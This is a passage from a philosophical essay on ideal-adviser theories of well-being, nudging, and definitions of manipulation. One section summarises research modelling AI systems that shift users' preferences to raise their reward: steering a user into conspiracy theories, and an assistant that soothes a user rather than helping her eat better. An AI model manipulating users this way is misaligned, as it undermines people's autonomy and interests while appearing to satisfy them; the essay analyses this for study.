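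Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related problem, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review by contrasting lives with flavours of ice cream. Someone who tries liquorice ice cream remains the same sort of person, so she can then try peach and compare the two. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each require a certain character. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer one.

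Norlin thinks Rosati shows that a fully informed person is puzzling but not impossible. He also observes that her arguments apply only if full information means knowing everything about one's options. If it means knowing as much as the person can know, the theory may survive. That much knowledge seems enough for most of Maya's decision, since she can compare having savings with having none without living every possible life. It might not be enough if investing also meant moving in with her brother, working in his kitchen and becoming a different sort of woman over twenty years.

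The LessWrong post offers another reply. Its authors are interested in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, who develop along different paths and then vote and bargain over what to recommend. No version has to live every life, but none can compare her own life with all the others either. The authors concede that this might be fatal to a definition of someone's good, but they are proposing a way to estimate what the person values, and an estimate can be useful without being perfect.

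### Why listen to the ideal adviser?

Even if an ideal adviser is possible, Rosati also asks why anyone should care what the adviser recommends. The adviser may need more empathy than the person she is advising has, so that she can understand how it feels to hear one's faults pointed out. Her advice may then rest on concerns that the person does not share. Norlin compares this person to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of him wants him to.

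Railton's reply is partly psychological. If someone wonders whether a thing is really good for her, and then becomes vividly convinced that she would not want herself to want it if she knew all the facts, she will usually count that against it. By Shemmer's account, Rosati partly agrees and allows the ideal adviser some authority if the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek advice. Unaware Maya went to her adviser because she was worried about money, and information about the rent is directly relevant to that worry.

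Rosati also objects that Railton's kind of theory identifies a person with her current motivations, even though she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that her ideals are among her motivations. This seems right about Guilty Maya. She already wants to be less ruled by guilt, so an ideal adviser who started from her motivations would start from that wish as well.

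Zhuang supports the worry about authority with the example of David, a miserable traveller who wants to turn on the radio and doesn't know there is a music festival nearby. If we can tell what his idealised self would want only by already knowing that music is good for David, the theory is circular. If we can tell because he already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, but Railton wanted it to be independent of that. And if he would come to love music only because he was idealised, it's hard to see why that should matter to him now.

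The last possibility covers two cases. In the first, actual David would enjoy the festival as soon as he got there. Sobel would say that the festival suits him even if he doesn't want to go, just as a flavour of ice cream can suit someone who has never tried it. In the second, David would enjoy the festival only after years of musical training, so his ideal self's pleasure is no reason for him to go tonight.

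Shemmer asks what standard the ideal adviser would use. If the adviser wants leisure for himself but hard work for his actual self, we might conclude only that he is perverse. We could require him to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting someone's well-being, which the theory is trying to define. Railton's wording helps a little, because the adviser has to imagine being in the actual self's place and doing the hard work himself. Shemmer proposes that the adviser should give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, at least on the word of someone she has good reason to trust. In his example, an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require is in no position to recommend conversion to a self who finds it unreasonable.

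The ideal adviser becomes stranger as she learns more. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors performing a computation no human could understand. This other self warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether his other self has discovered something precious or gone wrong. More information gives an adviser more authority up to a point, but the actual person must still be able to recognise her concerns.

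### Why improve a desire at all?

David Enoch thinks that subjectivists are not entitled to idealise desires. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel discusses at length, he gives the example of a watch. It makes sense to check that a watch has a good battery, because there is a correct time for it to show. But if the watch's reading determined what time it was, any reading would be correct, and a better battery would not make it more accurate. Similarly, if desires make things good, there seems to be no reason to prefer well-informed ones. The obvious reason would be that they better track what is good independently of our desires, but a subjectivist cannot give that reason. Enoch concludes that subjectivists have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, which give the wrong answers, and no good reason to rely on better ones.

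Sobel answers that the informed person is tracking what her options would really be like, not their value. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best might have him cleanse his palate between samples and vary the order of the flavours. These precautions make sense even if the tester has no opinion about which flavour he ought to prefer. When a person wants something because of a false picture of it, her desire is in a sense for the thing she imagines. Sobel grants that she also desires the actual thing, so he avoids the mistake Socrates made about the tyrant. He claims only that an informed desire is more genuinely for its object.

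This answer works well for Unaware Maya, who wants a share in a restaurant with an affordable rent, but her brother has no such share to sell. However, it supports only improvements that give a person a more accurate picture of her options. It does not explain why an ideal adviser should also be calm, highly intelligent or empathetic, except where these traits help her see what the options are like.

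Enoch was not satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Subjectivists disagree about how much idealising they need. Lemaire would do without ideal conditions. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that subjectivism requires them, but that both sides have overlooked the different roles they can play.

### Which idealisation?

Carlsmith's main objection is that there are many ways to idealise a person, which may lead to different values, and nothing singles out one way as correct. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no false statements or logical errors, would turn her into an egoist. If she read it, she would think it had enlightened her, but now it looks to her like brainwashing. Full information seems to include the novel, so she has to decide whether her fully informed self is an improvement or a victim of the book.

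The order in which she learns things might also matter. Railton hoped that we could predict a fully informed person's desires by adding one limited change of belief after another, but he admitted that this works only if the order makes no difference, which he called a "big 'if'". In ordinary life the order often does make a difference. A person who reads the novel at sixteen may take it very differently from someone who reads it after raising three children.

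Letting the altruist decide which kind of reflection to trust may not settle the question, because she may be torn about that too, or her preferred method may be a bad one. If we ask which method she would choose after ideal reflection, we already need to know what ideal reflection is. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Many methods would also lead the people who use them to endorse them, just as someone converted by the novel will probably recommend reading it.

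One reply is that the different methods might produce similar results, which Carlsmith thinks is possible but far from guaranteed. Another is to accept some vagueness, as we do with the word "bald". None of Carlsmith's plausible idealised selves would want to devote his life to eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake, even if they disagree about much else. He concludes that idealised selves are best seen as candidate advisers, and that a person still has to choose which ones to listen to.

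His objection is a bigger problem for some uses of informed desire than for others. Almost any sensible way of informing Unaware Maya would include the rent clause. With Guilty Maya, the answer might depend on whether we imagined her thinking alone on a quiet morning or just after dinner with her brother. Carlsmith asks why anyone should prefer "a cool hour, instead of a hot one", even though the quiet morning sounds better. If we say that she sees more clearly when calm, we have to explain what she sees, and her love for her brother might be more vivid to her at dinner.

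### Correcting means and correcting ends

Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. Someone who tells him what is in the bottle corrects a false belief about how to get what he wants. The man can keep all his goals, and he will almost certainly be grateful.

Carlsmith lists eight cases in which a person's attitudes seem mistaken, but thinks only one is straightforwardly like the petrol case. In it, a man tries to make his puppy happy without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. The other cases include a woman who would give up a cause if she realised she had adopted it to impress a friend, and a man who would give his money to charity instead of buying a piano if he pictured more vividly the lives it could save. Carlsmith suspects that theories of idealised desire get some of their appeal from simple cases like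 the petrol one.

An adviser can therefore tell Unaware Maya about the lease without first settling what well-being is. Hubin, Sobel and Railton would all agree that she should know about it, and so would most objectivists. Enoch does ask Hubin why intrinsic desires should count for more than other desires, but this gives no one a reason to let the man drink the petrol, because the dispute is about why something is good for him.

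It can be hard to tell a belief about means from an end. Guilty Maya may want to make amends partly because she thinks her brother still blames her for the accident. If he forgot about it years ago, telling her so would correct a factual mistake and might end her wish to invest, but the adviser cannot know in advance whether it would. She might still feel guilty about the accident itself, and then her remaining disagreement with the adviser would be about how much that guilt should count.

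Vivid information raises a similar difficulty. The adviser could describe in detail what it is like to be eighty and unable to pay the heating bill, or he could describe her brother locking up the restaurant for the last time because nobody would lend him the money. Both descriptions might be equally true and relevant. By choosing which scene to make vivid, he could push her towards one goal or the other without ever telling her what to want.

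Devoted Maya has no false belief left to correct. The adviser can still tell her he thinks she is giving up too much, and he may be right if the objectivists are. But she already knows everything he knows about the restaurant, so he would be arguing with her about what matters in a life.

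## Who gets to say what an audience really wants?

Suppose Devoted Maya's adviser is convinced that she is wrong to invest in her brother's restaurant. He can tell her that the investment is bad for her, or he can tell her that she doesn't really want it, that she is only being sentimental, and that the real Maya would keep the money. The second claim is much harder to answer, because he can attribute any objection she makes to sentimentality.

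### Speaking for someone's real self

In his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described how the second kind of remark becomes dangerous in politics. He distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, being one's own master. Self-mastery suggests a person with two selves, a rational one that ought to rule and an impulsive one that ought to obey. The danger begins when somebody else claims to speak for the rational self. That person may make three claims, each bolder than the last.

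1. I know what is good for you better than you do.
2. If you were as rational and wise as I am, you would not resist me.
3. Your real self already wants what I want for you, so I am not coercing you at all.

Berlin grants that the first claim can be true, and that coercing people for a goal such as public health is sometimes justifiable. He objects to the third, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what a man would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. Anyone who accepts the third claim can bully or torture people in the name of their real selves. Rulers have also identified the real self with a church, a class or a state rather than an individual.

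Socrates made a claim of the third kind when he told Polus that tyrants do not do what they want. It did no harm in that conversation, but a ruler could use the same argument on his subjects. Theories that appeal to an ideal adviser don't have to make this claim. On Railton's theory, what such an adviser would recommend is good for Maya, but that doesn't imply that she already wants it. If her human adviser thinks she is making a mistake, he too can call it her mistake without claiming that she really wants what he recommends.

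In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the most ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and that when the public meddles in purely personal conduct, it probably "interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He reasoned that a majority judging duties to others has only to consider how some behaviour would affect its own members, but its view of private conduct is at best some people's opinion of what is good for other people, and often just its own taste. His examples include the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power, and the American states that had recently banned alcohol.

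He was arguing against compulsion and left people free to persuade one another, but his point about knowledge applies to persuaders too. Maya's adviser knows more than she does about leases but less about how she would feel walking past her brother's empty restaurant. He also did not think that people are the best judges of everything. He thought buyers judge education badly because those who most need it usually want it least.

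Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, raised a difficulty for both men in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Powerful people can win open disputes or keep them from coming up. Lukes added that they can also shape what others want, so that nobody sees anything to dispute. If this happened to the woman taught from childhood to want no money of her own, a listener who takes her at her word leaves her upbringing unquestioned.

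Lukes held that people's real interests are what they would choose for themselves with a fair degree of autonomy, especially from those who have power over them. He did not conclude that theorists should decide for the woman. He suggested watching what people do when that power weakens, for instance whether people at the bottom of the Indian caste system took opportunities to escape it. This is better than guessing, but such opportunities are rare, and in the meantime anyone can dismiss an unwelcome answer as a product of power. Berlin's warning seems most useful here. A person can suspect that the woman's upbringing has misled her about her interests without claiming that she secretly wants a bank account.

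### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor, proposed a standard meant to keep planners from imposing their own values. Their book *Nudge* (2008) recommends steering people through small changes to how a choice is presented, such as reminders and default options, while leaving every option open. The aim is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares this to a satellite navigation device, which has better information about the roads than the driver but directs her to the destination she chose. He accepts that this is paternalism, but only about the means people use to reach their goals.

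The standard works well for three of his examples, all people who wanted the result before anyone steered them towards it. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his pills, and he is glad when his doctor sends him text messages. Edna, a professor, always meant to join her university's retirement plan but never did, and she is pleased when the university enrols her automatically. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and he gives up after the government puts pictures of diseased smokers on the packets.

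The cases of Mary and Thomas are harder. Mary's employer enrols her by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, the employer enrols her in an expensive plan with generous cover, and she likes that one just as much. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor dwells on what he could lose by refusing it, and he agrees to have it. In a parallel world, the doctor dwells on what he could lose by having it, and he refuses. Whichever way others steer them, Mary and Thomas both think they are better off for it.

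Sunstein admits that in such cases the planner has to investigate people's welfare more directly, perhaps by finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He adds, correctly, that the standard still rules out some changes, such as moving a cafeteria's salad to the front when its customers dislike it. But this doesn't help with Mary, who would be happy with either plan. Somebody has to decide which plan to make the default, and her own judgement can't settle it.

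Mary may have no true preference beneath her inertia, if Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) are right. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they note that many economists try to recover what people really want by removing the effects of ignorance, inattention and weak will from their choices. They argue that this method assumes each of us contains a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner chooser or shown that it would always have a preference.

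One of their examples is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Some students said how much money they would take instead of a mug, while others received a mug and then said what price they would sell it for. Both groups were choosing between a mug and cash, but the median value was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

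They also imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. Suppose he had Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. This SuperReasoner, as they call him, would know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would give him. He might still find nothing that settles how to weigh health against pleasure. If he felt drawn to whatever was in front, he could take it without breaking any rule of reasoning. A manager then couldn't decide how to arrange the counter by asking what SuperReasoner would choose, because his choice would depend on the arrangement.

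They accept that people sometimes have true preferences. Some energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, and it is fair to say that a customer who picks the more expensive one by accident has made a mistake. Their argument shows only that people can lack true preferences, and that this may happen exactly where a persuader has the most influence.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists by arguing that we can do without an inner chooser if we think of rationality as structural, which means roughly that it depends on whether a person's attitudes fit together and not on how she reasons. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's nickname for a perfectly rational person.) This seems to help with Edna, whose failure to enrol was inconsistent with everything else she wanted. It helps less with the mugs, because a student could make her valuations consistent by settling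 on $3, $7 or anything in between.

In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) points out that Thomas's judgement depends on how the doctor presents the operation, so the doctor cannot use that judgement to decide how to present it. Thomas's contentment also may not last. Just before the operation, he might look at a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused.

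### When persuasion changes the judge

These cases raise a circularity problem. If an adviser makes someone want a thing and then cites her satisfaction as proof that he served her, he is relying on something his own persuasion produced. She might have been just as satisfied if the advice had been bad. Sunstein himself recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, when the broken hero finds that he loves Big Brother.

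The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar complaint about advertising in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that if firms create the wants their goods satisfy, those wants can't justify making the goods. He compared the consumer to a man "assailed by demons" who give him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

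Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that this reasoning would discredit almost everything people care about, because apart from food, shelter and sex, we learn most of our wants from other people. Nobody would want to read novels if no one had ever written any, but this hardly shows that novels are worthless. Hayek also observed that no single producer decides what people want, since each is only one influence among many. Others doubt that advertising is so powerful. The philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that it very seldom undermines anyone's autonomy, and in 1997 Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence that its critics greatly overestimate its power.

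Hayek was right that a want can be worth satisfying wherever it came from, but the problem of circularity is about evidence. A pupil taught to love Jane Austen's novels really does love them, but that doesn't by itself show that the teacher chose well, because a different teacher might have made the pupil equally fond of something worse. Hayek's point about competing influences is more helpful, since a person who hears from many persuaders can compare them. It helps less when one adviser talks to the same person every day.

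Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model that situation mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI designers commonly describe a person's preferences with a single reward function, which scores each thing the system might do. In this model, the person has a different reward function for each mental state he could be in, and the system's actions can move him from one state to another. The authors call a situation normatively ambiguous if no rule for choosing actions is best according to all the reward functions he could come to have.

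In their main example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores it at +100. Suppose the designers tell the system to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, constant exposure totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any run of more than two steps, the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted, although nobody set out to deceive him.

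The designers could instead use only the preferences Bob starts with. That protects him if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system will keep him that way and draw him back in if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either rewards some influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system can do very little. Better data about Bob would not solve the problem, because the model already assumes that the designers know all his preferences and how they change. They also observe that exactly the same numbers could describe a different story in which the influence looks desirable. So we cannot tell a good change from a bad one just from who approves of what and when.

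### Four tests

If the audience is the judge, we still have to say which of its judgements count. There are at least four ways to do this.

We can ask for consent in advance. Sugden mentions the panic buttons that let online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. According to a news report, customers of one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week. A gambler who presses the button in the morning may be furious about it at midnight, and it seems right to uphold the earlier choice. But advance consent is the wrong test for Jonathan, another of Sunstein's characters, who liked talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings put him off. He would probably not have agreed beforehand to a campaign designed to frighten him out of a habit he enjoyed, though the campaign may have saved his life.

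People can also approve of nudges in general without consenting to be nudged themselves. Sunstein cites surveys in which strong majorities in countries including the United States, Germany and Italy favour nudges towards healthy living. Sugden suspects that many of these people think nudges are good for others and put up with being nudged themselves. When Sunstein asked about 200 people whether they had a self-control issue, 70 per cent said yes. But he began the question by telling them that many people believe they have one, which Sugden calls "a classic nudge in itself".

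Judging persuasion by whether people endorse it afterwards works for Jonathan, who is glad he stopped and can't imagine why anyone would phone while driving, but not for Bob, who is equally glad to have discovered the conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant has learnt that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries than when it keeps encouraging them to eat better, so it soothes hers, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She endorses the result, though it would have horrified her at the start.

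A third test is whether the influence would survive full disclosure of the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. Suppose a surgeon gives the first figure, then adds the second and explains that he led with survival because it makes people agree. If the patient now hesitates, her agreement depended on not noticing what he was doing, and the test rightly exposes this. But the test can miss guilt trips and nagging, which work even though they are usually obvious to the person being pressured. Maya's mother could say, "I am going to make you feel terrible until you help your brother," and still succeed.

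Finally, we can look for agreement between people who were persuaded and people who were not. If an adviser talks some customers into switching to a cheaper tariff for identical electricity, those who switched and those who never met him will agree that paying less is better. Infante and colleagues describe a similar rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who propose that planners respect the preferences a person shows in every context and accept the ambiguity that remains.

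Carroll and colleagues propose a version for one person who could change in several ways. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if, for every mental state θ that the person could reach,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop).

Here EU_θ is the total reward he can expect, as scored by his preferences in state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Each of his possible selves must think the policy at least as good as being left alone. This protects Bob, because his sceptical self would object to the conspiracies. But any possible self has a veto, so a man who starts out attached to unhealthy patterns of thought could block therapy that he would later be grateful for. In many settings the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Agreement can also be too easy to get. If everyone in a town had the same upbringing, the people an adviser persuaded and the people he did not may agree only because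 somebody else persuaded them all long ago.

The table applies the tests to four of these cases.

| Influence | Consent in advance | Endorsement afterwards | Full disclosure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke's pill reminders | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Jonathan's road-safety warnings | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Bob's conspiracy theories | Fail | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
| An open guilt trip | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Fail |

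Luke's case is easy because he wanted the pills all along. Jonathan and Bob are more revealing, because both objected beforehand and approved afterwards. Most of us think persuasion helped Jonathan and harmed Bob, and the obvious reason is that phoning while driving is dangerous, whereas the conspiracies, we assume, are false. None of the tests directly covers whether the beliefs are true. The disclosure test comes closest, since Bob might lose interest if he learnt that the system picked its material to make him easier to please, but he might also decide that this was part of the conspiracy.

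### Methods that work for false claims too

Persuaders usually believe that what they say is true, so telling them to persuade people only of truths isn't much use. Hoffman, in *The humility argument for honesty*, asks them to consider what would happen if they were wrong. Suppose a friend describes a conflict with her partner, and the solution seems obvious. One approach is to tell her the main considerations on each side and why they seem to favour a certain course. Another is to make every forceful argument available, skip the drawbacks, get her to promise to act, and check up on her in a few days.

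The friend knows things about her own life that her adviser doesn't. If he lays out his reasons, she can notice that he has misunderstood the situation, or that one of the drawbacks would be intolerable to her, and ignore his advice. The forceful approach works about as well whether he is right or wrong. Hoffman says it destroys information the two of them could have used together, even if the adviser never lies. Mill makes a similar point about what each person knows of her own circumstances, but he applies it to law rather than persuasion.

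To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose an adviser's recommendations are right 70 per cent of the time. When he explains himself honestly, people follow 80 per cent of his good recommendations and 30 per cent of his bad ones. When he uses pressure and flattery, they follow 90 per cent of both. Out of 100 recommendations, people follow 56 good ones and 9 bad ones if he is honest, and 63 good ones and 27 bad ones if he uses pressure. Pressure therefore adds 7 successes and 18 mistakes. If a success and a mistake matter equally, and people follow his recommendations at these same rates, pressure is worthwhile only if he is right more than six times in seven.

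So the argument does not rule out all pressure. A doctor who is almost certain of her diagnosis, and whose patient is refusing treatment out of panic, may well be above the threshold. But an adviser has to estimate his own accuracy to know whether he is above it, and the people most tempted to use pressure are probably those who feel surest, whether or not they have reason to. Hoffman uses himself as an example. His neck was sore from doing pull-ups, but the only explanation he could find online was neck cancer. If he had believed it, he could have described his symptoms to his doctor in whatever way best fitted that diagnosis, to make sure the cancer was treated.

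Sticking to facts is not enough to make persuasion depend on the truth, since Maya's adviser could move her in either direction by choosing which true scene to describe vividly. Hearing the considerations on both sides protects the friend in Hoffman's example.

People sometimes want a push. A graduate student in Hoffman's circle kept putting off sending a paper to her academic adviser. Her friends asked whether there was any good reason not to send it, and they began urging her on only after she said no. They delayed their evening out until she had emailed it. Asking first mattered because their encouragement would have worked just as well if the paper hadn't been ready. Maya's adviser can ask her the same sort of question in person. If he writes one stirring letter to ten thousand savers, he won't find out which of them have a good reason not to do as he says.

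## Can persuasion that benefits its audience still be manipulation?

Suppose Gorgias told one of his brother's patients that the surgery would hardly hurt, and the man believed him, had the operation and recovered. Gorgias served the man's real interests, but many people would still say Gorgias manipulated him, and some would add that he shouldn't have. To decide whether they are right, we need to know what manipulation is and what makes it wrong when it is wrong.

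Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, has defended two of the definitions below. In the entry's example, Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has tried reasoning with her and failed. He could still charm her, nag her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her know that he will sulk. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation. A good definition would explain what they have in common without also counting it as manipulation when an applicant wears a suit to a job interview.

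### Hidden influence

One popular idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message makes someone buy a drink without thinking about it. None of Irving's tactics would count, because Tonya thinks about what he says to her.

On a more promising version, manipulation is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. This explains why people feel "played" when they discover they have been manipulated. A woman who hands over her purse at gunpoint knows why she did it, but a man who cleans the house because his partner falsely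 told him that his mother was coming to visit learns only later that he had misunderstood his own reasons.

But some manipulation is done openly. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) collects several examples from other philosophers. In one of Anne Barnhill's, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. In one of Moti Gorin's, a man competing for promotion with a recovering alcoholic drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of his aim. She relapses, and he gets the job.

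Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator usually tried to hide his strategy and failed. They say that once the target knows about the strategy, she can take it into account like any other influence. That may be true of some guilt trips, but the man in Gorin's example never tried to hide anything, and knowing his plan did not make his colleague want a drink less. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether a car salesman has manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer is. Governments might conclude that they should train customers instead of restraining salesmen.

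This definition does not mention the target's interests. Susser and colleagues do ask whether an influence exploits a person's weaknesses or helps to correct them, and they don't count nutrition labels as manipulation. But a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level seems plausibly manipulative to them, even though it is meant to benefit customers.

### Trickery

Noggle's first definition of manipulation, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), covers both open and hidden influence. Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as psychological levers that a manipulator adjusts, each with an ideal setting. Our beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. Our desires should match what we think we have most reason to do. Our emotions should fit the situation and draw our attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move her away from these ideals.

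The account is strongest in cases like that of Shakespeare's Iago, who destroys Othello largely by insinuation. He draws Othello's attention to a misplaced handkerchief and stirs up a jealousy that the facts do not justify. The account also covers cases in which nobody comes to believe anything false. In one such case, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knew what he wanted, but his sulking leads her to give his wishes more weight than she should.

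Noggle measures these ideals by what the influencer believes, just as we judge lying by what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but not a liar. So whether a technique is manipulative can depend on the beliefs of the person using it. If a friend describes starving children vividly because he thinks you care too little about them, he is trying to move you towards the ideal, and Noggle calls this a kind of counselling.

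The philosopher Gillian Brock objected with the case of a sincere advertiser, who plays on people's emotions but believes his product deserves the excitement. Noggle accepts that this man does not manipulate anyone, though his methods may be wrong for other reasons. That seems right as a judgement of his character, but it is less helpful to his customers, whom he treats just as a cynic would. Noggle's account also has difficulty with nagging and peer pressure, which need not trick anybody.

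The ideals concern truth, relevance and fit, not welfare, so Gorgias manipulated his patient even if the operation went well. Barnhill's 2014 definition is similar but adds the target's self-interest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, the target must fall short of the ideals in ways that typically don't serve her interests, or probably don't serve them in her present situation. A trick that helps its target can still meet this definition. False beliefs about surgery typically don't serve patients, so Gorgias's lie may well count as manipulation even though it helped this one. A coach who persuades a nervous runner that she is slightly fitter than she is might not be manipulating her, if that sort of mistake usually helps runners.

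We should be wary of giving interests a larger role, because if a definition makes bad results the mark of manipulation, anyone who disapproves of a choice can say that somebody must have manipulated the chooser. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller on sales practices they considered manipulative. She said that they inferred manipulation from customers' making choices the two economists considered irrational, and that this showed contempt for people poorer than they were. Her complaint may be unfair to them, but it illustrates the risk.

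### Pressure

Nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail are easier to explain as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. She is not convinced she should take it, but gives in to stay on good terms with him. The drug is medically necessary, so this account allows for manipulation that benefits its target.

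Iago is the obvious counterexample to the view that all manipulation is pressure, because Othello feels no pressure from him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore say only that it is one form of manipulation. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more of Irving's tactics, but it does not explain why we use one word for two such different kinds of influence.

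### Mistakes and carelessness

A second account, from Noggle's 2025 book, is that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives the target a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure gets her to act against her better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. A father who buys his daughter a phone after a week of nagging, though he still thinks it's a bad idea, has made the second kind of mistake.

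But giving in to pressure is not always a mistake. Suppose Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she cancels a holiday. If the friendship matters much more to her than the holiday, cancelling may be the sensible choice, yet Irving's threat looks like a clear case of emotional blackmail. Noggle could call it coercion instead, though few people would use so strong a word. Mistakes are usually bad for the target's interests, but a particular mistake can be lucky. Gorgias's patient, for example, was right to have the operation despite being wrong about the pain.

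Klenk instead defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude, as careless influence. Someone manipulates you if he tries to get you to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method shows you any reasons you may have to do so. He would have used the method even if it had shown you no reason. Iago fits this description, and so does Gorin's rival, even though he hid nothing.

"Careless" is slightly misleading here, because this kind of manipulator may care a great deal about his target. Klenk mentions parents, and planners who arrange people's options for their benefit. Both may carefully work out what a person has reason to do, then choose a method because it works, whether or not it helps the person see that reason. Maya's adviser would be careless in this sense if he had checked every clause of the lease and then kept her out of the restaurant by frightening her about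 her brother's temper.

This account seems to count too much as manipulation. People smile at a clerk in the hope of better service, and hardly anyone asks whether the smile reveals a reason to the clerk. Klenk can accept that this is manipulation, because on this account the word implies no criticism, and Klenk suspects that much manipulation is permissible, such as parents' manipulation of young children. But then, even if we agree that an adviser has manipulated someone, we don't yet have a reason to object.

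### Is manipulation usually bad?

Shlomo Cohen thinks we mostly should not object. In *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his 2025 book, he describes an ordinary morning. You have set the alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. Your toothpaste contains a white pigment added only to suggest cleanliness. Your small daughter won't take off her pyjamas, so you tell her that if she dresses faster than you, it will show she is grown up. On the stairs you manage a big smile for the grumpy landlord.

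Cohen doubts that any definition could cover all this. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that its instances resemble one another without sharing a single essential feature. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine connects them. It fits better the more an influence gets into someone's head, exploits her vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects she does not want or departs from what people expect in the situation. Whether she wants the effects is therefore one consideration among several. If the daughter is pleased with herself once she is dressed, her parent's remark is a less clear case of manipulation, but may still be one.

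In a forthcoming article, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that no feature that would make an act wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. For example, a shy guest may relax if the host pretends to need help in the kitchen, but giving the guest reasons to relax would probably not work.

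The encyclopedia entry replies that people who call something manipulation usually mean to criticise it, and that a definition as broad as Cohen's leaves this out. Cohen seems right that there is nothing wrong with the pyjamas example. But the reply also seems fair, because on his definition, calling an act manipulation does not explain why it is wrong when it is.

### Why harm is not the whole explanation

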